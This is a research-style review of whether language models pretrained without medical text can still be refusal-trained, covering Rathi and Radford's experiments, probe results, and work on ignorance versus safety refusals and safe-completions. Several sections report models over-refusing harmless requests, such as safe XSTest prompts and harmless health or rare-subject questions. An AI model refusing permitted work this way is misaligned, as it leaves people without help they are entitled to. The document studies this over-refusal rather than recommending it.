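In a variant of the experiment, the models learned to refuse health questions with a single special token instead of a written sentence. The table compares each filtered model with the unfiltered baseline in both versions.

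| Pretraining | Written refusals | Single-token refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Refused medical questions about twice as often as the baseline, with no notable rise on Alpaca | Refused medical questions substantially more often than the baseline |
| Loss masking | Refused medical questions slightly less often than the baseline, with no notable rise on Alpaca | About level with the baseline |
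| Document filtering | Refused Alpaca requests almost as often as medical questions | Slightly behind the baseline, with few refusals on Alpaca |

The token-removal model was trained on almost no medical text and could not answer medical questions, yet it learned to decline them better than a model that could answer them. This suggests that a model does not have to understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it; otherwise, the token-removal model should have done worst.

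The model trained with loss masking had also lost its medical knowledge, and refusal training worked about as well on it as on the baseline. This supports the claim that such a model can still be taught to refuse, but not the claim that token filtering in general makes alignment easier, because only token removal had that effect.

With written refusals, the document-filtered model failed as Jeff Wu's argument would predict. It learned to refuse but hardly learned which requests to refuse. This would worry a developer, because document filtering is the usual method. The single-token variant makes the failure look less serious, because there the same kind of model rarely refused Alpaca requests, so it could tell them apart from medical questions. Rathi and Radford's linear probes also reliably identified medical text from the document-filtered model's activations, so its trouble with written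 refusals can't simply be a failure to recognise medicine.

It is unclear why the form of the refusal makes such a difference. One possible explanation is that a written refusal begins with common words that also begin ordinary answers, so training the model to use them for health questions makes them more likely everywhere. A special token has no other use, so training can tie it to health questions without affecting other responses. But this explanation would apply to all four models, and only the document-filtered one over-refused. Until someone explains or reproduces that difference, it seems unwise to conclude that document filtering makes refusal training fail.

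### The unfiltered model refused surprisingly little

A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so if token removal roughly doubled the unfiltered model's rate, the unfiltered model refused at most about half of the held-out medical questions. It had been trained specifically to refuse such questions. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer than the unfiltered model.

The token-filtered models generalised as well as the baseline or better, as Rathi and Radford say, but the baseline had not learned to refuse well. A safeguard that lets through half of all requests would be a poor one. For loss masking, "can still be aligned" therefore means only that the filter did little extra harm to refusal training that already wasn't working very well.

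Model size alone is unlikely to explain why Rathi and Radford's baseline didn't refuse more reliably. Maini and colleagues' ordinary model was about as big, and it seems to have complied with only about a tenth of harmful requests right after post-training, though the requests and the training data were different.

The refusal training may have been too light. Rathi and Radford reused the settings from the chat training, which made a single pass through its data at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Those settings suited 460,000 conversations, but HealthSearchQA is far smaller, so the models would have had much less practice at refusing than at chatting. If so, longer training might have brought all four models close to 100% refusal on medical questions, and the advantage of token removal would be only that models learn to refuse faster. That would still be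 useful to a developer, but less so than a lasting improvement in control. Plotting refusals against the amount of refusal training would show whether the advantage lasts.

Another plausible reason is that the unfiltered model knew a fair amount of medicine and had just been trained to answer whatever it was asked, so refusal training had to replace reasonable answers that the token-removal model couldn't give. This can't be the whole explanation, because the loss-masked model had also lost its medical knowledge and refused no more often than the baseline. The two filtered models differed in how much medical text they had processed, and Rathi and Radford's own explanation builds on this sort of difference. They suggest that refusal training mainly requires the model to distinguish tokens it has been trained on from tokens it hasn't.

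Errors by the judge are a less likely cause. Claude had to decide whether each written reply counted as a refusal, and the filtered models' replies to medical questions could be rambling or incoherent. But token removal also did much better in the version that used a special token for refusals, which can be detected without judgment.

Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three seeds, which gives some protection against chance but doesn't show how much the results would change if they pretrained the models again. Chance differences in pretraining could easily explain the loss-masked model's small shortfall, though they probably couldn't explain a doubling.

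### Questions near the border

The two sets of test questions are also very easy to tell apart. The health questions are mostly short and phrased like web searches, whereas Alpaca mixes questions with instructions to write, rewrite or sort things. A model could do quite well by refusing anything that sounds like a search query, without recognising medicine at all. All four models could have used this shortcut, so it doesn't explain why token removal did better. But a good score on these two sets is weak evidence that a model has learned to tell medical questions from other requests.

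Refusal is hardest to get right on questions just outside the removed domain. A developer who filters out dangerous virology still wants the model to help a pupil with cell division. For a model that never learned medicine, the equivalent test would be a set of harmless biology questions, but Rathi and Radford report no refusal rates for such questions.

There is some reason to expect trouble with biology questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's figures, token removal raised the loss on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones, and by eight times as much as on general knowledge. This suggests that biology is partly unfamiliar to a model trained without medical tokens. If such a model learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, it will probably refuse some biology questions too, and the token-removal model that did best on HealthSearchQA might then do worst on biology. Testing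 on Alpaca would barely reveal the problem, because most of its requests are unrelated to either subject.

Work on ordinary models suggests the same. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) starts from the idea that refusal training teaches models to associate refusal with features of the harmful prompts, and that harmless prompts often share those features. When the harmless training data was around 22,000 Alpaca examples, Llama and Qwen models began to refuse many harmless requests. A set of only 248 harmless examples, written to share those features with the harmful ones, led to far fewer of these refusals. Rathi and Radford also used Alpaca as their harmless set, so their models may have learned to refuse more broadly than intended. Testing them on more Alpaca examples would not reveal this.

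The filters' definition of medicine deliberately left out pregnancy and psychiatry, so text on both stayed in the corpus. But someone who asks about morning sickness or depression would consider it a health question. A model trained on that corpus might answer such questions while refusing a similar one about heart disease. Rathi and Radford give one refusal rate for all of HealthSearchQA, which could hide differences between topics.

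The wording of a question could also affect whether the model refuses. "What is the treatment for an arterial thrombus?" contains a term that the token-removal model has almost never seen, while another HealthSearchQA question, about dry lips, contains only everyday words. If unfamiliar words prompt the refusal, a user could get around it by describing a disease in plain language, perhaps without meaning to. Rathi and Radford did not break down the refusals by wording or try prompts designed to defeat them.

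Rathi and Radford also tested refusals at only one model size, though they measured medical knowledge across a range of sizes, so they have no refusal trend to extrapolate to the far larger models that companies deploy. A larger model might learn the intended rule from fewer examples. It might also infer more of the missing subject, as Wu expected, which would make that subject less unfamiliar to it.

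### Has anyone repeated it?

The follow-up work from 2026 has mostly examined how well filtering removes knowledge and how quickly fine-tuning restores it, which was the other half of Rathi and Radford's study. Marosi and Antal argue that their own results predict both trends Rathi and Radford found in that half. Glarou and Jaggi came closest to a replication by rebuilding two of the filters, but they also measured knowledge and relearning rather than refusals. They remark in passing that filtering gives a model "no explicit signal" about how to behave on the removed subject. The finding that refusal training works after token removal therefore still depends on Rathi and Radford's models.

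Repeating the experiment should be affordable, since Glarou and Jaggi trained their billion-parameter models on five A100 graphics processors, which is modest hardware for the field. Their main method would also add a useful comparison. They filter out medical documents, but after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The resulting model has processed a good deal of medical text but is still bad at medicine. If refusal training works as well on this model as on a token-removal model, ignorance of medicine probably makes refusals easy to teach. If it works no better than on the baseline, the advantage of token removal more likely comes from the model never having read the words.

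## Why would refusal survive the loss of a subject when detoxification suffers from the loss of toxic text?

Toxic writing consists largely of ordinary words. A model pretrained on clean text has still read "women", "stupid" and "deserve" many times, so to recognise abuse it has to detect how the writer uses them. Medicine has more specialised vocabulary. A model trained with token removal has hardly ever read "thrombus", so it could recognise a medical question because some of the words are unfamiliar.

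Rathi and Radford use this difference to explain why their result doesn't contradict the research on toxicity. In their view, refusal training on a removed domain mostly requires a model to distinguish tokens it has seen from tokens it hasn't. Recognising toxicity is harder because even a filtered model has seen the tokens, just not in toxic contexts. On this account, Li and colleagues' clean models were hard to detoxify because they lacked examples of common words used in toxic ways, while the token-removal model easily learned to refuse because medical text was unfamiliar.

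### How well the explanation fits

Rathi and Radford also describe the distinction as one between "trained" and "untrained" tokens, which is not quite the same thing. Loss masking keeps medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. If that were enough to make the words stand out, the loss-masked model should have learned to refuse better than the baseline, but only the token-removal model did. So if the account is right, it probably matters whether the words appeared in the model's input during pretraining, not whether the model was trained to predict them.

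This explanation only partly fits the results for document filtering. Document filtering leaves in medical phrases scattered through other pages, so medical words should have stood out less than they did after token removal. That would explain why the document-filtered model refused fewer medical questions than the token-removal model when the refusal was a single special token, but not why the same kind of model refused so many unrelated requests when it had to write its refusals in words.

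The contrast between the two vocabularies is also less sharp than it seems. Token removal hides the medical uses of "virus" but leaves the ones about computers, and a rare medical term may consist of word pieces that appear in other words. The model must therefore be sensitive to unfamiliar combinations and uses, not just to individual tokens missing from its training data. Toxic text also includes some words that a filter can make rare. If the account is right, a model pretrained on the original C4, which was filtered using a list of banned obscenities, should easily learn to refuse prompts containing those words but still miss hateful statements in polite language. That would be a fairly direct test, but none of the toxicity experiments described earlier included the comparison.

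The results may also differ because the researchers set their models different tasks. Li and colleagues wanted models to continue a text without becoming offensive, so the model had to control its own writing word by word. Rathi and Radford wanted a stock reply to a certain kind of question, which only requires the model to recognise the question. A rough idea of the subject might be enough for the second task but not the first, regardless of vocabulary. The refusal training by Maini and colleagues comes closest to a comparison on the same task. Their filtered model did slightly worse, which weakly favours the vocabulary explanation over the task explanation.

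### What the probes found

Rathi and Radford checked their explanation with two sets of linear probes. The first set classified about two million labelled tokens as medical or non-medical, using activations from different layers of each model. Probes on the filtered models did only marginally worse than probes on the baseline. The gap was larger for small models trained with token filtering, but it closed as the models grew. A model can evidently still distinguish a subject from other text after that subject has been filtered out of its pretraining data.

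The second set of probes had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease in text from medRxiv, a website where researchers post medical papers before peer review. The filtered and unfiltered models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text. But the token-filtered models were substantially worse at telling the two subjects apart than both the unfiltered baseline and the document-filtered model. This would be expected if the two subjects had merged into a single category of unfamiliar text. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed domains, although they think it leaves enough for refusal training.

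The second result deserves limited weight because all the models in it had 61 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as those in the refusal experiment. The gap in the first test closed as model size increased, and the gap in the second might too. A larger model could learn from context that some unfamiliar words relate to brains and others to outbreaks, particularly under loss masking, which keeps those words in the model's input.

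The probe results also don't explain the main refusal result on their own. The probes detected medicine at least as well in the unfiltered baseline as in the token-removal model, yet the token-removal model refused more medical questions. A plausible explanation is that during fine-tuning, a model learns to associate refusal with unfamiliarity more readily than with medicine as a topic. The probes can't confirm this, because they only show that information is available in a model's activations, not whether the model uses it when it refuses.

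An ordinary model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of a user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the formatting markers that follow it cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings don't always match closely. Deleting the markers, without changing the requests, lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. A probe could therefore find clear signs that a request is harmful in the activations of a model that goes on to comply.

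A better test would alter the familiarity signal inside a model and see whether its refusals change. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports such an experiment on ordinary models, using directions in a pretrained model's activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about an entity. Shifting the chat version's activations along these directions changed whether it declined a question or made up an answer. This is good evidence that pretraining can produce a familiarity signal and that post-training can attach refusals to it. But lacking facts about one entity is a much smaller gap than lacking all of medicine, and Rathi and Radford did not try the same intervention on their filtered models.

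### Recognising a subject without sorting it

Suppose a model can recognise questions about a removed domain but can't tell which are harmful. Users ask it 1,000 questions about the domain, 100 of them harmful. If the model recognises the domain 90% of the time and refuses whenever it does, it will refuse 90 harmful questions and 810 harmless ones.

Better recognition wouldn't help with the harmless questions. If *d* is the share of questions that the model recognises as belonging to the domain, then

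> harmful share of refusals = (d × 100) / (d × 100 + d × 900) = 10%

The *d* cancels out, so the harmful share of the refusals always equals the harmful share of the questions. At 99% recognition, the model refuses nine more harmful questions and 81 more harmless ones. To raise the harmful share of its refusals, the model has to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones within the domain.

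| Invented model | Harmful questions refused (of 100) | Harmless questions refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises 90% of the domain, no sorting | 90 | 810 |
| Recognises 99% of the domain, no sorting | 99 | 891 |
| Refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless questions | 90 | 90 |

A test like Rathi and Radford's would give the model in the first row an excellent score, because it refuses 90% of questions in the domain and, if it recognises other subjects correctly, none outside it. Rathi and Radford counted refusals of their health questions as successes, even though the questions were harmless. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop an ignorant model from inventing medical advice, since its answers to the 810 harmless questions would have been worthless anyway. But those refusals are a poor result for a developer who wants the model to help with the harmless part of the subject.

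The neurology probe doesn't show how well a filtered model could tell harmful questions from harmless ones, since both of its subjects are harmless. Harmful intent often shows in everyday words. A model can understand the difference between "How do I make it spread?" and "How do I stop it spreading?" without knowing any virology. The model would struggle most when the danger lies in a technical detail, such as which of two procedures with unfamiliar names is hazardous.

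### "I don't know" and "I won't"

When a subject has been filtered out of pretraining, the questions the model can't answer are also the ones the developer wants it to decline. Its refusals therefore don't show whether refusal training taught it to admit ignorance or to follow a prohibition. If the refusals depend on ignorance, they might disappear once someone supplies the missing information.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with seven to nine billion parameters. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it asks about something fictional or unverifiable, and another because it makes a similar request about something real but sensitive. For instance,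 the first might ask how to find the phone number of an invented institute, and the second how to find the phone number of a real private person. The other two prompts are slightly edited versions that the model should answer.

Son and colleagues found one direction for ignorance refusals and one for safety refusals by taking the average difference in activations between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, so the two kinds of refusal have much in common. The directions diverged sharply only in the last layers. There, their shared part favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between them separated words about available information from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

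Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds afterwards. Steering gave the idea some support. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Llama. In the examples they show, the parts specific to each kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that 11 refusal directions all reliably produced refusals, but with different dominant styles.

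The overlap is lopsided, however. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance 80% to 86% of the time, but one trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. If a filtered model's refusals come from unfamiliarity, they may therefore be a poor basis for refusing harmful requests it does understand.

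Son and colleagues also tested the models after training them only to decline questions they couldn't answer. The harmful requests below come from AdvBench, and the safe prompts come from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Safe prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21% → 31% | 26% → 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% → 24% | 35% → 55% |
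| Gemma 2 9B | 57% → 70% | 83% → 69% |

Learning to say "I don't know" made all three models refuse more harmful requests, but it also made two of them refuse many more safe prompts. The starting refusal rates for harmful requests are oddly low, given that the same Llama model refused 96% in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The prompts or the grading probably differed, so the changes in refusal rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

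The damage was reversible. When Son and colleagues followed the training on ignorance with safety training designed to limit over-refusal, the models refused 15% to 32% of the safe prompts. When the training on ignorance came last, they refused 66% to 84%. A developer who teaches a filtered model to refuse might likewise be able to correct its over-refusal afterwards. But none of these models had a subject filtered out of its pretraining data, and declining a question about an invented institute may not work like declining one about a whole science missing from that data.

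### How much does a refusal draw on?

Wu worried that a model needs to understand bad material to respond to it well. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested how much of a model's moral understanding its refusals depend on. He identified directions in the activations of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. He then took 42 matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, and swapped parts of the activations within each pair. A score of 1 in the table would mean that swapping only the moral directions had the same effect as the full swap.

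| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25. Swapping a single harmfulness direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as swapping all 16 moral directions. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a narrow sign of harm and little on the broader moral distinctions the model can make.

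The refusal mechanism also seems to form largely during post-training. The moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, whereas the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. If that holds more widely, post-training could still build a refusal mechanism after filtering, and filtering would only limit the cues it can respond to.

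This makes it easier to believe that a model can refuse questions about a subject it doesn't understand. But the evidence for a narrow cue is limited. The confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal, based on only 42 pairs, included zero. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusals relied on the moral directions about as much as judgments did (0.85 against 0.79). The result for a Qwen model was inconclusive, and the evidence for OpenAI's GPT-OSS was only correlational.

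Reblitz-Richardson didn't test filtered models either, and Rathi and Radford's models can't have used the cue he found. A question such as "Can lung cancer be cured?" contains no sign of harm, so the models must have relied on its topic, unfamiliar words or style. With a hazardous subject, a filtered model might be able to use both unfamiliar words and any signs of harm in the ordinary ones.

### Two untested predictions

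If a token-removal model refuses questions because their words are unfamiliar, it should make two kinds of mistakes that a model would not make if it refused because the topic is medicine. The questions in this table are invented.

| Question | A model that refuses medicine | A model that refuses unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|
| "What does a raised troponin level mean?" | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Why does my chest hurt on the stairs?" | Refuses | Answers |
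| "How do you reef a gaff mainsail?" | Answers | Refuses |
| "How long should I boil an egg?" | Answers | Answers |

Rathi and Radford's refusal rates test neither prediction.

The sailing question illustrates over-refusal on other rare subjects. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) gives indirect support for expecting this. It found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. In Rathi and Radford's refusal training, the health questions were probably the main source of unfamiliar material for the token-removal model, and every one came with a refusal. The model may well have learned to refuse any question about something it doesn't know.

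A developer could try to fix this by training the model on harmless questions about rare subjects, paired with proper answers. But the same finding suggests that if the model doesn't know enough to produce those answers itself, the training may teach it to confidently make up answers to unfamiliar questions, including medical ones. Rare questions that the model already knows enough to answer should be safer, though the developer would have to find out which ones those are.

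The chest-pain question is an example of the opposite mistake, and a model could likewise fail to refuse a harmful request in everyday words. This problem would affect almost all of some subjects, such as fraud and psychological manipulation. They have little technical vocabulary, so removing text about them wouldn't make many words unfamiliar. If the account is right, refusal training on those subjects should give results closer to those for toxicity than to those for medicine.

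A technical subject can also remain partly familiar if the model has learned something similar. Marosi and Antal pretrained a seven-billion-parameter model on a corpus without Rust, a programming language that has much in common with others. Its Rust code still compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. They didn't try to teach it to refuse questions about Rust, but the unfamiliarity account implies that filtering would help less with such refusals than it did with medicine, because Rust is more familiar to a model that can already write some of it.

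## Can such a model be taught to do more than refuse?

Refusing requires very little of a filtered model. The model's knowledge matters much more if a developer also wants it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within the removed domain and to answer the harmless ones well.

### A fever and a stiff neck

Suppose a user writes, "I've had a fever since last night and now my neck is too stiff to bend." Fever and a stiff neck can be signs of meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Bacterial meningitis can kill within a day. The table lists some invented replies and what a model would need to know to give each reliably.

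| Reply | Example | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with medical questions." | That the question is about medicine, or just that it is unfamiliar |
| Urgent referral | "This could be an emergency. Go to a hospital now." | That these symptoms are dangerous together, though each is usually minor alone |
| Accurate explanation | "These can be signs of meningitis. The bacterial form needs antibiotics within hours." | What the illness is, how it shows itself and how doctors treat it |

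The referral is probably the best short reply for this user. It contains hardly any medical information, so the wording should be easy to teach. The hard part is teaching the model when to give it. Users will soon stop taking a model seriously if it sends everybody to hospital, even people with dry lips.

A simpler option is to give one stock reply to every health question, such as "I can't judge symptoms, but if you are getting worse quickly, call a doctor or an ambulance now." This takes no more medical knowledge than a flat refusal, because the user judges whether they are getting worse quickly. Rathi and Radford trained their models on one-sentence refusals and could presumably have trained them on this sentence about as successfully. It may be about the best reply that a model with no medical knowledge can give.

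A stock reply works less well on a hazardous subject, where the developer wants the model to answer some requests and refuse others. For example, the model should tell a pupil why the flu vaccine changes every year, but it shouldn't tell anyone how to make flu spread more easily.

### How the filtered models answered

Rathi and Radford tested how well their four chat models answered questions from HealthSearchQA before any refusal training. Claude Sonnet 4 marked each answer yes or no on three points: whether it tried to address the question, whether it was fluent English, and whether its statements were true. (An answer could count as true without answering the question.)

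The paper gives two versions of the result. According to the main text, the token-filtered models' answers were four times less coherent and relevant than the baseline's and ten times less correct. According to the chart's caption, token filtering reduced correctness by up to 20 times, and relevance and coherence by three. Since there were two token-filtered models, "up to" might reconcile the figures for correctness, but not those for relevance and coherence. The baseline can't have scored above 100%, so if the main text is right, at most a quarter of the token-filtered models' answers were coherent and relevant, and at most a tenth were correct. Document filtering did less damage than token filtering.

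The paper also includes each model's answers to five randomly chosen questions. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a rare and dangerous form of food poisoning.

| Model | Its explanation of botulism |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | Food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*, whose toxin causes the illness |
| Document filtering | Contaminated food, but with *Salmonella* and fungal toxins among the causes |
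| Loss masking | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Token removal | Cell division, repeated several times over |

When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models treated a cold as at least partly related to low temperature. They seem to have used the everyday meaning of the word. This could weaken a safeguard that depends on medical questions looking unfamiliar, since a familiar word used in a medical sense may not look unfamiliar.

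The document-filtered model's answer about diabetic retinopathy is more worrying than an answer that blames botulism on cell division, which few users would act on. It described the disease as a rare genetic condition of the pancreas that affects "about 1 in 1,000 people". Diabetic retinopathy is a common complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. A diabetic who believed the answer might skip an eye examination, and its tone would give them no reason to doubt it. Because document filtering leaves the model more fluent and partly informed, its mistakes may be harder to spot than those of a token-filtered model.

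A confident reply that blames a cold bedroom could delay treatment for the user with the stiff neck. Developers who filter for safety usually focus on misuse, where a wrong answer seems harmless or even welcome. Unless post-training stops a filtered model from answering, the filter reduces the risk of deliberate harm partly by adding a risk of accidental harm.

### Can fine-tuning supply the missing knowledge?

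One possible remedy is to fine-tune the model on good medical answers. Its success would depend on whether fine-tuning can add knowledge or only brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* that alignment is mostly superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports their claim that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it the format in which to talk to users. The main evidence was that very little data seemed to be enough to align a model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the amount as about 1,000 examples and cites later work in which fine-tuning mainly changed words that carry style. If that is right, a few thousand sample answers would teach a model pretrained without medical text to sound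 like a doctor, but would not teach it medicine.

Some critics of the hypothesis have shown that on many tasks a model keeps improving through a good deal of post-training, which shouldn't happen if it already had the ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replies that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to settle this. It offers a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job. A removed domain is an easier case than most of those in dispute, because 1,000 answers can't contain a medical education, however one defines knowledge.

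*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and compared each one's results before and after. Fine-tuning helped most on tasks where the pretrained model had shown no ability, which seems to contradict that idea.

However, the tasks that OLMo never learned in pretraining included summarising news articles, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each task, the prompt supplies the facts and the model has to learn what to do with them. Sun and Dredze therefore provide good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a new task, but little evidence that it can teach a new subject.

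*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the teaching of facts more directly, by fine-tuning models to answer questions from memory and varying how many of the training examples contained facts the model didn't already know. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) rose in proportion.

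This fits the earlier worry that training a model on answers it couldn't have produced itself may teach it to make things up. For a filtered model, those would include nearly every medical answer.

Later work mostly supports this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reviews research in which teaching models new knowledge at this stage made them hallucinate more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. In the medical case, a model newly taught that a fever and a stiff neck can mean meningitis might suggest meningitis for a sore knee. The same paper points out that earlier experiments mostly used question answering from memory and mixed different kinds of knowledge, so the size of the effect in other tasks is less clear. All of this research concerns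 models that lack particular facts, and a model that lacks the whole subject would probably learn new facts even less easily.

A developer could train the model on far more medical text than an ordinary fine-tuning set contains, but that would effectively undo the filter. It might make more sense to teach only a harmless part of the subject, such as which symptoms are urgent. But if the filter can separate that part from the rest, it would be simpler to leave it in the pretraining data.

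### Teaching a model to say that it doesn't know

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to admit its ignorance. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* reports that models tend to answer unfamiliar questions the way their fine-tuning data answers unfamiliar examples. If those examples are answered with admissions of ignorance, the model should give similar answers to other unfamiliar questions.

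With an ordinary model, the developer first has to find out what it hasn't learned, typically by testing it on many questions. Filtering makes this much easier, because the developer already has a classifier that marks the removed subject and could use it, perhaps with some adaptation, to choose the questions. But the classifier can't show what the model learned from text that slipped through the filter. The document-filtered model had learned that botulism comes from food, for instance, so a claim to know nothing about botulism would be slightly untrue.

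"I wasn't trained on medicine, so I can't tell whether this is serious" is better for the user than "I can't help with that" because it gives them a reason to ask somebody else. The training would closely resemble Rathi and Radford's refusal training, with different replies. It would probably have the same weaknesses, including over-refusal, which also rose in two of the three models that Son and colleagues trained to decline questions they couldn't answer.

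The model also can't truthfully say it doesn't know once it has a relevant page in its context. And that answer doesn't separate the pupil from the would-be attacker, since both would get it.

### Partial answers

Developers of ordinary models have been moving away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had learned from refusal training to base its responses on the user's apparent intent rather than on the danger of the information. In the paper's example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

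Safe-completion training judges the model's output instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training strengthens those that score well, then refines this behaviour. The reward for each reply is

> reward = helpfulness × safety

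Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the reply follows a written policy, and helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative. The two scores are multiplied, so a seriously unsafe reply gets a total score of zero however helpful it is. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reply to a question about a hazardous subject | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
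|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and an alternative | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Accurate general overview | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| False general overview, if the grader misses the errors | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, with similar safety. OpenAI was evaluating its own method and, apart from the human review, used AI models to score the replies. Still,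 the controlled comparison is fairly good evidence that graded answers can work for a model that knows the subject.

A filtered model would struggle with the middle option. To give a sound overview of how viruses spread, it needs to know how they spread and to judge which details would make harm easier. That judgment is hard when all the details are equally unfamiliar to it.

The training process would have trouble too. In the first stage, the model drafts its own example answers with the safety policy in its prompt, and a judge discards the unsafe ones. A filtered model would draft nonsense, which might not violate the policy. Drafts from a model with more knowledge of the subject would be full of facts new to the filtered model, and training on them could lead it to hallucinate. In the reinforcement stage, the grader would need knowledge of the removed subject, or it could reward a fluent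 falsehood as much as the truth.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on knowledge, however. A filtered model could learn to give general safety advice. On the four-point scale, a reply with safety advice but no direct help scores 2, while a flat refusal scores 1. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a related method for ordinary models, which keeps the decision to refuse but steers the reply towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. Such a reply looks more realistic for a filtered model than a partial answer, as long as the alternative is something like "ask a pharmacist" and not medical advice.

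A narrow filter might also produce some of the effect of safe-completion training by itself. If the developer removes only the operational details and leaves the general subject in, the model can give an overview and little more. Rathi and Radford's filter was much broader, since it aimed to remove clinical medicine altogether. No study has yet trained a filtered model, broad or narrow, to give graded answers.

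### Could general values carry over?

A model may not need to know much about a subject to recognize that a request is wrong. If post-training has taught it to care about not hurting people, it might apply that concern to subjects it knows little about. This is the most promising argument that a filtered model could tell acceptable requests from harmful ones, because a virology filter leaves almost everything people have written about right and wrong in the training data.

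*Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (1a3orn, 2025) tests whether a model that learns to endorse a set of values will also refuse requests that violate them. 1a3orn fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on 6,000 examples. Of these, 45% were ordinary questions and answers, 45% expressed Catholic beliefs without refusing anything, and 10% were refusals for non-moral reasons, such as a question being gibberish or needing live information.

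The resulting model refused 80% of about 40 requests that a Catholic would object to, such as a request for arguments in favour of abortion, but only 8% of 40 unrelated ones. When trained without the non-moral refusals, it refused only 17% of the objectionable requests. It apparently needed examples of refusing for other reasons before it would refuse on moral grounds. This is encouraging for a filtered model, because training it to admit ignorance would supply such examples.

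The pretraining data must have contained many examples of Catholics refusing things, so 1a3orn invented a religion whose followers worship grass and abhor monoculture. They may not eat bread made from a single grain or keep a lawn of one kind of grass. After training on 12,000 examples, just under half of them about the religion, the model refused about 60% of the requests that broke its rules, though none of its training data showed anyone refusing on these grounds. The result also shows that fine-tuning can teach some new facts, at least about a small and simple subject.

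Some of the failures occurred because the model hadn't learned the doctrine properly. When asked for a single-grain bread recipe, it tried to follow the religion's rules but got them wrong. It supplied a recipe and explained that the recipe honoured the divine unity of one grain, a made-up principle that is the opposite of what the religion teaches.

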